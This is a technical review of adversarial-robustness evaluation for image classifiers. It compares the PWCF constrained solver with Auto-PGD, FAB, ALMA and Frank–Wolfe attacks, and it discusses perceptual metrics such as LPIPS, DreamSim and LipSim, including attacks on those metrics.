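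The stopping test has to allow for kinks. A smooth function's gradient is zero at its minimum, but the slope of |z| is −1 on one side of its minimum and +1 on the other, however close the search comes. Because these two slopes average to zero, PyGRANSO keeps the gradients from recent nearby points and solves another quadratic problem to check whether some weighted average of them is close to zero. Liang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 for both this stationarity test and constraint violation. In their example runs, the objective improved only marginally after both tests had passed.

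Auto-PGD and FAB have no such test and stop after a fixed number of iterations. Liang and colleagues ran them for 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For many images, the search reached its best value only after 100 iterations, AutoAttack's default limit. This does not prove that AutoAttack's accuracies are wrong, because a later rise in the loss need not change a prediction. But an evaluator who uses only a fixed limit cannot tell which searches needed more iterations.

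PyGRANSO's algorithm has no proof of convergence. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on tests with 200 problems from control engineering. In *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Constrained Optimization*, Curtis and Overton (2009) prove that a related method converges to stationary points with probability one. However, that method samples gradients at many nearby points in every iteration, and the number of samples grows with the number of variables. For a CIFAR-10 image, this would mean thousands of passes through the network per iteration.

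### Folding thousands of constraints into one

Without changes, PyGRANSO converged slowly on images or returned poor solutions, partly because there were so many constraints. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a lower and an upper limit, which makes 6,144 constraints, and every constraint enlarges the quadratic problems the solver works through in each iteration.

Constraint folding replaces them with a single constraint:

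√(max(c₁, 0)² + max(c₂, 0)² + …) ≤ 0.

The square root of a sum of squares can't be negative, so this constraint holds only if every term is zero, which means every original constraint holds. The allowed set therefore stays the same.

Suppose a search has reached the three-pixel image (1.03, 0.5, −0.04). The first value is 0.03 too high, the second is valid, and the third is 0.04 too low. The folded constraint combines the six pixel constraints into one, with the value √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 and the gradient (0.6, 0, −0.8). A step of length 0.05 against this gradient changes the image by (−0.03, 0, +0.04) and gives the valid image (1, 0.5, 0).

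Folding creates a kink at the edge of the allowed set, which would be a problem for a solver that assumes smooth functions. PyGRANSO can handle the kink, so Liang and colleagues use folding to make the subproblems smaller. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, folding greatly reduced the iterations and time needed.

The tolerance needs some care after folding. A folded violation of 0.01 could mean that all 3,072 values exceed their limits by about 0.0002 each, which hardly matters, or that a single value exceeds its limit by the full 0.01. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, that single value would have changed by 0.04, a third more than the threat model allows. An evaluator should move the final image back inside the exact limits and run the classifier on it again.

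### The other adaptations

The ℓ∞ norm causes a separate difficulty because its gradient is usually nonzero only for the largest pixel change. For the perturbation (0.05, 0.04, 0.01) and a budget of 0.03, the gradient of the norm is (1, 0, 0), so it doesn't direct the solver to reduce the second change, which is also too large. PWCF limits every pixel separately, −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε, and folds these limits into one constraint. The excesses are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so the gradient of the folded constraint is about (0.89, 0.45, 0), and the solver can correct both pixels at once. In a test in the 2022 paper that allowed 600 seconds per run, only the version with both separate limits and folding finished in time.

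For the minimum-radius problem under ℓ∞, PWCF adds a variable t and minimises it, subject to the constraint that no pixel value changes by more than t. Under ℓ1, each value gets its own limit tᵢ, and PWCF minimises the sum of these limits. This makes the objective linear and moves the kinks of the norm into a folded constraint. On 17 of 18 CIFAR-10 images, this reformulation found much smaller ℓ1 radii than minimising the norm directly.

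In the ℓ∞ version, the objective t is about 0.01, while the folded constraint sums excesses over thousands of values and can start out far larger. Steering can only lower the objective's weight, so an objective that starts too small has little influence on the search. PWCF therefore rescales the objective from t to t√n, which multiplies it by about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. In an example without rescaling, the line search failed at around iteration 25, and the final radius was much larger than with rescaling.

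In the fixed-budget problem, the objective can instead be too large. Both cross-entropy and the margin loss can grow without limit outside the budget, as z did in the one-variable example, and the solver may keep increasing them while making little progress towards the allowed set. PWCF caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive margin means an error. In the 2023 version, it caps cross-entropy at ln N for N classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes. Above that value, the true class has a probability below 1/N, so some wrong class must have a higher one. Once the loss reaches the cap, it is flat, so the solver only has to satisfy the constraints.

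However, clipped cross-entropy is still not equivalent to classification error. In Robey and colleagues' example from the first section, both images have a cross-entropy below 2.3, so the clipped loss is still higher for the correctly classified one.

The last adaptation deals with poor starting points. PWCF runs a short search from each of ten random points, for example 20 iterations on the fixed-budget problem. It picks the result with the best objective among those that satisfy the constraints, or the one with the smallest violation if none do. It then repeats the search from that result's starting point, with a limit of 400 iterations for the fixed-budget problem and 4,000 for the minimum-radius problem. This saves computation but can discard a start that would have improved later.

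### PWCF and Auto-PGD at a fixed budget

The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, under each attack in the 2023 comparison. All the models had undergone some form of adversarial training. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if both attacks failed on it with both losses.

| Dataset, norm and budget | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | All four combined |
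|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 73.29 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.61 | 81.81 | 81.06 | 81.99 | 81.02 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81 | 69.44 | 67.71 | 88.71 | 68.20 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 75.04 | 42.44 | 44.06 | 42.50 | 43.52 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 75.04 | 46.78 | 47.54 | 73.92 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

With the margin loss, PWCF comes within about half a point of Auto-PGD in every row without using projection, which is a good result for a general method. However, the comparison omits the targeted version of Auto-PGD, the most dependable attack in Croce and Hein's experiments.

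Liang and colleagues also argue that the two solvers complement each other, because combining them lowers accuracy further than any single attack does. Most of that reduction comes from using two losses. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD with both losses already lowers accuracy to 67.33%, and adding PWCF lowers it by another 0.07 points. In the other rows, PWCF lowers it by at most 0.40 points.

A general solver can greatly overstate robustness, as PWCF does with cross-entropy loss under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 it leaves 88.71% accuracy, only 2.1 points below the accuracy without an attack, although the other attacks show that robust accuracy is at most 67.26%. On ImageNet-100 the overstatement is nearly 29 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that poor scaling is the cause. The gradient of cross-entropy grows as the loss rises, while the constraint violation stays the same or shrinks, so the loss comes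 to dominate the search. The margin loss does not have this problem.

PWCF's results also depend on details of the set-up. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 paper, the same CIFAR-10 model at the same ℓ∞ budget kept 73.6% accuracy under PWCF with cross-entropy and 72.8% with the margin loss. That version capped cross-entropy at 10 instead of 2.3 and enforced the pixel limits by clipping the image before it entered the network. The later version did 4.6 points better with the margin loss but 15 points worse with cross-entropy. These differences cast some doubt on the 2022 paper's claim that PWCF needs "little to zero parameter-tuning".

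### PWCF and FAB on the minimum-radius problem

Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with FAB on the minimum-radius problem, using 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100. Both attacks give upper bounds, so the smaller radius is always the better estimate.

| Dataset and norm | Median radius, FAB | Median radius, PWCF | Median difference per image (PWCF − FAB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 10.50 | 7.29 | −0.81 |
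| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.015 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0245 | 0.0252 | −0.00008 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ1 | 400.6 | 390.6 | −13.46 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 6.81 | 6.88 | −0.035 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.00002 |

PWCF has a clear advantage only under ℓ1, and the methods perform about equally well under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the median ℓ1 radius falls from 10.50 to 7.29 with PWCF, but the median improvement per image is 0.81. The differences vary widely between images (standard deviation 5.24), so the best estimate for each image is the smaller of the two radii.

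Running times also depend on the problem. On a single Nvidia A100 GPU, PWCF took roughly ten times as long as Auto-PGD at a fixed budget. On the minimum-radius problem, it was faster than FAB on average, except under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues recommend PWCF for evaluation, where reliability matters more than speed, but not for adversarial training, which has to attack every training image repeatedly.

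### Testing norms without a standard attack

PWCF is mainly meant for other distances. Liang and colleagues tried it on the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms and, in a separate experiment, on the perceptual distance LPIPS. In the 2022 paper, PWCF fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet-100 model on every image under both norms, but the budgets were very large. The ℓ8 budget of 0.70 would allow a change of about 0.16 to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image, ten times the ℓ∞ budget in the table above. Liang and colleagues said they had not tried to choose reasonable budgets.

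The 2023 paper contains better tests, on 60 CIFAR-10 images. The first uses the fact that the ℓp norm of a fixed perturbation never grows as p increases. The ℓ1.5 radius of an image must therefore be at least its ℓ2 radius, and its ℓ2 radius at least its ℓ8 radius. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, the dual-norm formula gives radii of 0.111, 0.100 and 0.078. PWCF's radii followed this order on every image.

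A solver can pass this test with a wrong answer. If it reported an ℓ1.5 radius of 0.3 for the two-pixel classifier, nearly three times the true value, the order would still be correct. A stricter test would measure the ℓ1.5 norm of the adversarial perturbation found under ℓ2. For the two-pixel classifier, that perturbation is (−0.06, −0.08), with an ℓ1.5 norm of 0.112. The ℓ1.5 radius cannot exceed this, so the answer of 0.3 would fail.

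The second test checks the minimum-radius results against the fixed-budget problem. If r is the true radius of each image, robust accuracy should be 100% at a budget of 0.8r and 0% at 1.2r.

| Norm | Accuracy at 0.8 times the found radius | Accuracy at 1.2 times the found radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

The errors at the two budgets have different causes. At 0.8r, PWCF fooled the model on one image under ℓ1.5 and on four under ℓ8, so the radii it had reported for these images were at least 25% too large. At 1.2r, it failed under ℓ1.5 on about eight of the 60 images (13%). The minimum-radius run had already found an adversarial example within that budget for each of them, so these failures are entirely due to the fixed-budget search. Random restarts did not prevent them, so an evaluator who uses PWCF at a fixed budget should also include any adversarial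 examples within that budget found by solving the minimum-radius problem.

A perfect result would still not prove that the radii are right, because the same solver runs both searches. Suppose an image has a true radius of 0.1, but every search misses the small region where the nearest adversarial examples lie and finds only a larger region that begins at 0.3. The minimum-radius search returns 0.3, the fixed-budget search fails at 0.24 and succeeds at 0.36, and the image passes the check. To show that the radii are close to the true values, an evaluator needs a different attack or, for a small network, an exact method.

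### What a stationary point does not guarantee

An evaluator can learn more from PWCF's stopping test than from an iteration limit. A run that reaches its limit without passing the test is unfinished, and the evaluator can extend it. Once a run passes, further iterations from that point would probably achieve little, although the worst perturbation may still be somewhere else.

The 2023 paper gives the example of maximising max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1, though for a different purpose. The maximum is 1, at x′ = 1, but x′ = 0 is a stationary point with value 0. The function is also flat for all negative x′, so the gradient there is zero and a solver that starts there stops immediately.

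Gradient masking can also make an attack stop too early. If the gradient of the loss is zero around the original image, that image is a stationary point. It also satisfies every constraint, because it has not been perturbed. A solver that starts there meets both stopping criteria and reports convergence immediately, even if adversarial examples lie well within the budget. Random restarts help only if some of them land where the gradient is useful.

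Constraint violation needs a separate test because a stationary point of the penalty function can violate the constraints. Curtis and colleagues warn that this typically happens when the weight μ is fixed too high. Steering makes it less likely, and the final violation check should catch any remaining cases.

### Penalty and primal-dual attacks

PWCF was not the first way to attack a model under a general distance. Penalty methods go back to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They turn the minimum-radius problem into an unconstrained one,

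minimise d(x, x′) + λ P(x′),

where P is positive while the classifier is still correct. The difficulty is choosing λ. Take the two-pixel classifier, with the squared ℓ2 distance as d and the positive part of the score as P. For λ = 0.02 the best perturbation is (−0.03, −0.04), which halves the score to 0.25 and leaves the prediction correct. From λ = 0.04 upwards it is (−0.06, −0.08), the smallest perturbation that works. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand would lower this threshold for λ to 0.00004.

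This problem also occurs with deep networks. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. Attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's therefore run a complete search for each of several weights, which is slow. PyGRANSO also minimises a penalty function, but steering adjusts the weight within a single run.

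Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMA, instead adjusts the weight through a multiplier, which it updates along with the image at each iteration. The multiplier rises while the classifier is correct and falls when the classifier is wrong. These updates made the multiplier jump, so ALMA averages it over time. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. A second parameter makes the penalty steeper if the attack has found no adversarial example and has stopped making progress. The constraint uses a form of the DLR loss so that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

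ALMA appeared two years before PWCF and covered ℓ1, ℓ2, LPIPS, a structural-similarity measure and a standard colour-difference formula. It was competitive with the specialised attacks for each distance its developers tested. Liang and colleagues did not compare PWCF with ALMA, so their results don't show which is stronger. PWCF can handle several arbitrary constraints and checks whether its search has finished, while ALMA is simpler and runs for a fixed number of iterations, usually in the hundreds.

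In *PDPGD*, Matyasko and Chau (2021) describe the search as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to minimise the distance plus the weighted penalty, and the other raises the weight as long as the classifier is correct. Both move at every iteration, so the attack doesn't have to restart for each weight. For non-smooth norms, the attack uses a proximal step, which for ℓ1 shrinks every pixel change by a fixed amount and sets the smallest changes to zero. Matyasko and Chau report better results than earlier attacks under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The proximal step is a short calculation for these norms, but it could be as hard as a projection for a non-smooth distance computed by a network.

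### Frank–Wolfe attacks and work since PWCF

For ℓp norms in particular, a specialised method existed before PWCF. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, from May 2022, looks for small changes that make a classifier confident in a chosen class. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) introduced Auto-Frank-Wolfe for this purpose, which works in any ℓp ball with p > 1. It takes the same kind of steps as the Frank–Wolfe attack on Wasserstein balls, and the best allowed image under each linear approximation of the loss has a simple form. If wᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i and γᵢ is the room left before that value reaches 0 or 1, the value changes in the direction of the gradient by

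min(γᵢ, (|wᵢ| / (pκ))^(1/(p−1))),

where the attack chooses the number κ so that the changes fit the budget. For ℓ1.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling the gradient at a pixel quadruples the change, up to the pixel limit. Earlier Frank–Wolfe attacks had ignored the pixel limits and clipped afterwards.

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* used ℓ1.5 budgets of 6 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no method to compare with for ℓ1.5 and ℓ8. They could have used Auto-Frank-Wolfe for the fixed-budget problem, which would have provided the independent check their tests lack.

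Researchers who need other ℓp norms have continued to use this method. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked nine network architectures on four datasets with p between 1 and 2, in steps of 0.05. They used Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every p above 1 and the special ℓ1 form of Auto-PGD for p = 1. Their review of attacks for general ℓp norms does not mention PWCF. Even for these norms, the change of solver between p = 1 and p = 1.01 abruptly changed the form of the perturbations. Auto-Frank-Wolfe became numerically unstable for values of p closer to 1, which is unsurprising because the exponent in the formula is already 100 at p = 1.01.

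To compare the perturbations, Duhme and colleagues set each budget so that the attack would reduce accuracy to a third of its normal value. They did not measure robust accuracy at a standard budget, so their results can't confirm or correct PWCF's figures for ℓ1.5.

Other recent work is narrower. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found that Frank–Wolfe attacks were faster and stronger than PGD in an ℓ1 ball, but this result was for logistic regression on MNIST, a far easier target than a deep network. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a primal-dual update to make perturbations less visible, but still project onto an ℓ∞ ball at every iteration. Both methods still need a simple allowed set. A general solver is most useful when the allowed set is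 not simple, for example when a second neural network computes the distance.

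## Evaluating robustness under perceptual distances

A perceptual distance compares the features that a neural network computes from two images, rather than their pixel values. A slight shift or blur changes many pixels but can leave these features almost the same. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) based a threat model on such a distance and introduced the first attacks for it. Liang and colleagues later used the same threat model to test PWCF.

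### How LPIPS measures distance

Laidlaw and colleagues chose LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2018. An image network works in layers, and each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of values, called channels, at every position. LPIPS compares two images in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the values in several layers.
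2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its Euclidean length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Divide the values in each layer by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that layers with large grids do not dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long vector φ(x), and compute d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose a position has two channels with values (3, 4), which step 2 normalises to (0.6, 0.8). A perturbation that doubles both values leaves the normalised values unchanged, so it adds nothing to the distance. A perturbation that swaps the two values changes the normalised values to (0.8, 0.6), which moves them by √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28.

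Zhang and colleagues also learned a weight for each channel from human judgements of similarity, but found that LPIPS works well without these weights. Laidlaw and colleagues leave them out, and for evaluation they use five layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The values in these layers are never negative, so two normalised lists can differ by at most √2, and the total distance cannot exceed √10 ≈ 3.2. Distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, so a budget is meaningful only for a particular network.

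DreamSim (2023) is a more recent metric of the same kind. It joins the outputs of three large vision models into one vector per image (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023, *LipSim*). The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. DreamSim's developers tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people choose which of two variations looks more like a reference image. It agrees with their choice in 96% of cases.

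### Why projection is difficult

An ℓp ball is convex, but an LPIPS ball need not be, because φ is nonlinear. Suppose an image has one pixel and the network has one feature. The feature is 1 at the pixel value 0.5, falls linearly to 0 at 0.25 and 0.75, and is 0 beyond them. A few ReLUs can compute this, and the example omits the normalisation. If the original pixel is 0.2, the value 0.8 is at distance 0 from it, but their average, 0.5, is at distance 1. With a budget of 0.2, the allowed values are those up to 0.3 and from 0.7 upwards, so the point 0.5 has two nearest allowed points, 0.3 and 0.7. For a real network, whose φ has many thousands of components, no formula gives the nearest allowed image.

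### The attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues

Perceptual PGD keeps the two-part structure of ordinary PGD. To choose a step δ, it replaces the loss and φ with linear approximations and solves

maximise ∇L·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ and η is the step size. The solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, so the attack makes its largest changes where they raise the loss without altering the features much. If the loss is equally sensitive to two pixels but the features are ten times as sensitive to the second, the first pixel changes a hundred times as much. Inverting JᵀJ would take too much computation for a real network, so the attack approximates the solution with five iterations of a standard method for linear equations.

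If the step ends outside the budget, the attack moves the image back. One version uses Newton's method, which repeatedly steps down the gradient of the distance and usually needs two or three steps. Another uses bisection to find a point at the limit on the straight line to the original image. Both return an image within the budget, but usually not the nearest one. The choice of method can change the measured accuracy. On one ImageNet-100 model, with distances computed using AlexNet, perceptual PGD left 45.2% accuracy with the straight-line method and 28.7% with Newton's. When distances were computed using the model's own features, the straight-line method gave the stronger attack.

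The Lagrangian attack is a penalty method. It maximises

L(x′, y) − λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

so the penalty is zero inside the budget and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever a search ends outside the budget, for up to five searches. It projects the final image if it is still outside. Unlike perceptual PGD, it can leave the allowed set during the search and come back elsewhere, which may be an advantage when that set has an irregular shape.

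The fast Lagrangian attack runs a single search in which λ rises from 1 to 10, and it omits the final projection. Laidlaw and colleagues designed it for adversarial training under LPIPS, where speed matters and occasional violations of the distance bound do little harm. They say it cannot be used for evaluation because its outputs may lie outside the threat model.

### What people noticed

To find out how visible the perturbations were, Laidlaw and colleagues showed pairs of ImageNet-100 images to online workers. A worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, workers answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

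Laidlaw and colleagues gave each attack a small, a medium and a large budget, roughly matched for visibility. The table gives the share of "different" answers, with the budget in brackets.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| ℓ2 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) |
| Colour changes (ReColorAdv) | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
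| Perceptual PGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| Lagrangian | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

The medium LPIPS budget is 0.5, and Laidlaw and colleagues used medium budgets for their main ImageNet-100 results. Perceptual PGD attacks at 0.5 are about as visible as ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit.

Across all attacks and budgets, average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers, a higher correlation than ℓ2 distance had. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare unlike perturbations, such as noise and warps. But the correlation is between averages, so there can be exceptions. At a budget of 0.5, workers noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often as perceptual PGD. The Lagrangian attack may use more of the budget, or it may find changes that are more noticeable than their LPIPS distance suggests.

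### One model, four solvers

Liang and colleagues ran PWCF and the three earlier attacks on the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100. The model had been adversarially trained against LPIPS perturbations and classifies 75.04% of unaltered images correctly. The budget was 0.5, and an output counted as a success only if the model misclassified it and it stayed within the budget. All figures in the table are percentages of the images.

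| Attack | Over budget, cross-entropy | Valid successes, cross-entropy | Over budget, margin | Valid successes, margin | Images left, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 5.4 | 25.5 | 0 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Fast Lagrangian | 73.8 | 3.5 | 41.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| Lagrangian | 0 | 80.5 | 0 | 97.0 | 3.0 |
| PWCF | 0.6 | 93.6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

All results in the last column use the same model, images, budget and margin loss. An evaluator who ran only perceptual PGD would report a robust accuracy of 61.5%, which is impressive beside an ordinary accuracy of 75%. PWCF found a valid adversarial example for every image, which puts the upper bound on robust accuracy at 0%. Since robust accuracy cannot be lower than that, the bound is exact, apart from the solver's small numerical tolerance.

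The fast Lagrangian attack shows why evaluators need to check that distances stay within the budget. With the margin loss, it found valid adversarial examples for only 56.8% of the images, but 98.4% of its outputs either succeeded within the budget or exceeded it. An evaluator who never measured the distances could therefore report a success rate as high as 98.4%. That figure would happen to be nearly right for this model, but for a more robust one, an evaluator who skipped the check could count many over-budget images as successes.

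With cross-entropy, perceptual PGD had almost no effect. Its 25.5% success rate is barely above the 25% of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. The success rate apparently includes those images, since PWCF could not otherwise reach 100%.

The accuracy Liang and colleagues found under perceptual PGD is twice the 31.1% that Laidlaw and colleagues had reported for a model with the same kind of training. The cause of the difference is unclear, though the choice of projection alone changed accuracy under perceptual PGD by 16.5 points in the earlier experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues also reported 1.6% accuracy under the Lagrangian attack. That result had already shown in 2020 that such models had almost no robustness at this budget, and PWCF removes the last few points of accuracy.

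### Is a budget of 0.5 too large?

Liang and colleagues also solved the minimum-radius problem under LPIPS for 85 ImageNet-100 images. Every radius they found was far below 0.5. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work on this problem with a perceptual distance. However, ALMA also handles LPIPS and could have provided an independent check.

Liang and colleagues conclude from the small radii that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget. This does not follow, because a radius depends on the model as well as on the metric, and small radii show that this model is weak at 0.5. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has zero robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so all its radii are at most 8/255, yet nobody takes this as proof that 8/255 is too large.

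If perturbations should pass unnoticed, the human study gives some support for a smaller budget, since workers noticed 27% of the Lagrangian attack's changes at 0.5 and 14% at 0.25. If only the correct label should stay the same, 0.5 may be acceptable or even cautious, because people can notice a change and still recognise the object. Workers did not name what they saw, so the study doesn't show whether the labels stayed the same. The study also predates PWCF, and a solver that searches an LPIPS ball more thoroughly might find images that look more different from the original than those the workers judged.

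Liang and colleagues make a valid practical point that if every model scores zero at a budget of 0.5, evaluators cannot use that budget to rank them. An evaluator who wants a ranking needs smaller budgets or the radii themselves.

### Attacks on the metrics

Metrics such as LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, so an optimiser can attack them as it attacks a classifier. If a metric assigns a large distance to a change that nobody sees, the threat model excludes that change and the classifier may look more robust than it is. Small distances for obvious changes can make the classifier look less robust than it is, because the threat model then admits perturbations that may alter the correct label.

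In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for perturbations that moved LPIPS features as far as possible while keeping the ℓ∞ norm at or below 0.05, a size they treat as nearly imperceptible. Nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation images ended at an LPIPS distance above 0.5, which Ghazanfari and colleagues treat as the point at which people begin to see a difference.

Both assumptions are weak. Laidlaw and colleagues found that visibility rises gradually, with no threshold at 0.5. *R-LPIPS* also uses learned weights and squared differences in its formula, so 0.5 may not mean the same thing on its scale. An ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 is almost 13/255, and workers in the human study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ perturbations at just 8/255. The experiment shows that LPIPS can rise sharply within a modest ℓ∞ ball, but some of those changes may well be visible.

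The evidence against DreamSim is stronger because the perturbations are much smaller. Ghazanfari and colleagues used Auto-PGD to alter only the reference image in each NIGHT example. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and to 0.9% at 2.0. Guessing would give 50%, and the attack reversed nearly every judgement at the larger budget. In another test, on 500 ImageNet images, ℓ2 perturbations of at most 1.0 raised the average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy to about 0.6. Pairs of unaltered photographs at similar distances show plainly different things.

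### Robust and certified metrics

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to the metric. During training, an attack perturbs one of two distorted images, and the metric learns to match human judgements of which is closer to the reference despite the attack. For distortions produced by neural networks, ordinary LPIPS matched human judgements in 83.5% of cases, and in 68.4% after an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on one of the images. R-LPIPS scored 83.0% without the attack and 74.8% with it, so it recovered less than half of the loss. The gain was smaller for some other distortions, and in one test with colour changes R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under attack, so its robustness varies with the type of distortion and is not guaranteed.

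Ghazanfari and colleagues then replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the perceptual attacks. This lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 9.8% to 0.2% under the Lagrangian attack and from 26.6% to 4.3% under perceptual PGD. They present this as a stronger attack, but both versions used a budget of 0.5 even though the two distances have different scales. R-LPIPS tends to give the same perturbation a smaller value, so the same budget may allow larger changes. A fair comparison would first match the two budgets by how visible the changes are.

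LipSim offers a proof. Its network f is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the output never moves farther than the input does in ℓ2 distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained it to imitate DreamSim's features and then tuned it on NIGHT. Every output vector has length 1, so the distance between images a and b is 1 − ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩. If a perturbation δ alters image a, this distance changes by

|⟨f(a + δ) − f(a), f(b)⟩| ≤ ‖f(a + δ) − f(a)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

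A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 can therefore change a LipSim distance by at most 0.1.

The same property can be used to certify judgements about which of two variations, x₀ or x₁, is closer to the reference. The certified radius is the difference between their distances from the reference, divided by the distance between their feature vectors, ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂. If LipSim gives distances of 0.30 and 0.42 and the feature vectors are 0.6 apart, the radius is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, so no perturbation of the reference with an ℓ2 norm below 0.2 can reverse the order.

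LipSim gives up some agreement with people to get its guarantee. The version with the widest training margin matches human choices in 82.9% of cases, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. Its certified score, the share of cases that are both correct and provably stable, is 66.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. Attacks reduce agreement far less than these certificates allow. Under Auto-PGD at a budget of 2.0, LipSim kept 72.2% agreement, while DreamSim had almost none. However, the proof covers only the much smaller radii, and even 0.42 is less than a tenth of the medium ℓ2 budget in the human study.

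The larger limitation for a threat model is that the proof guarantees only that a small pixel change produces a small distance, not that images a small distance apart look alike. A metric that assigned distance zero to every pair of images would satisfy the inequality but be useless, because it would allow any change. Making a metric less sensitive enlarges the set of allowed changes at a given budget, so a robust metric needs its own human study before anyone chooses a budget for it.

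### LPIPS values in recent attacks

Many newer attacks use a perceptual metric without setting a strict limit on it. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman et al., 2025) takes weighted averages of the images produced by ten existing attacks, most of them designed for ℓp norms, in several successive stages. It learns the weights by minimising a loss that favours a low probability for the true class and a high structural similarity (SSIM). On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, DASH had an average success rate of 99.8% with an SSIM of 0.94, while AdvAD, an earlier perceptual attack, reached 79.1% with 0.83. DASH is better on both measures, so the comparison is sound, but it does not give the model's robust accuracy under any fixed perceptual limit.

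An attack can always bring an image within an LPIPS limit by moving it back towards the original, because LPIPS is continuous and is zero at the original. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a straight-line projection. The difficulty is keeping the image misclassified. Nafi and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that an attack cannot strictly clip an image to an LPIPS or SSIM limit, although the simple clipping used for ℓ∞ does not work for these distances.

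Other researchers keep the ℓ∞ limit and measure LPIPS afterwards. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker et al., 2025), for example, attacks detectors of AI-generated images and compares each altered image with its original.

| ℓ∞ budget | Mean LPIPS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The spread at each budget is wide, although all the images come from one attack. Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling the perturbations imperceptible because a low LPIPS value shows that the measured distortion is low, but not whether it is visible.

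At a fixed ℓ∞ budget, LPIPS depends on the attack as well as the image. Dai and colleagues compared seven attacks, each with and without their own modification, at a budget of 16/255. Average LPIPS ranged from 0.128 to 0.343. The perturbations mostly reached the full budget, but the ℓ∞ norm is the same whether a perturbation changes a few pixel values by that amount or most of them. Their modification reduced one common attack's LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 at the same budget, with a slightly higher success rate.

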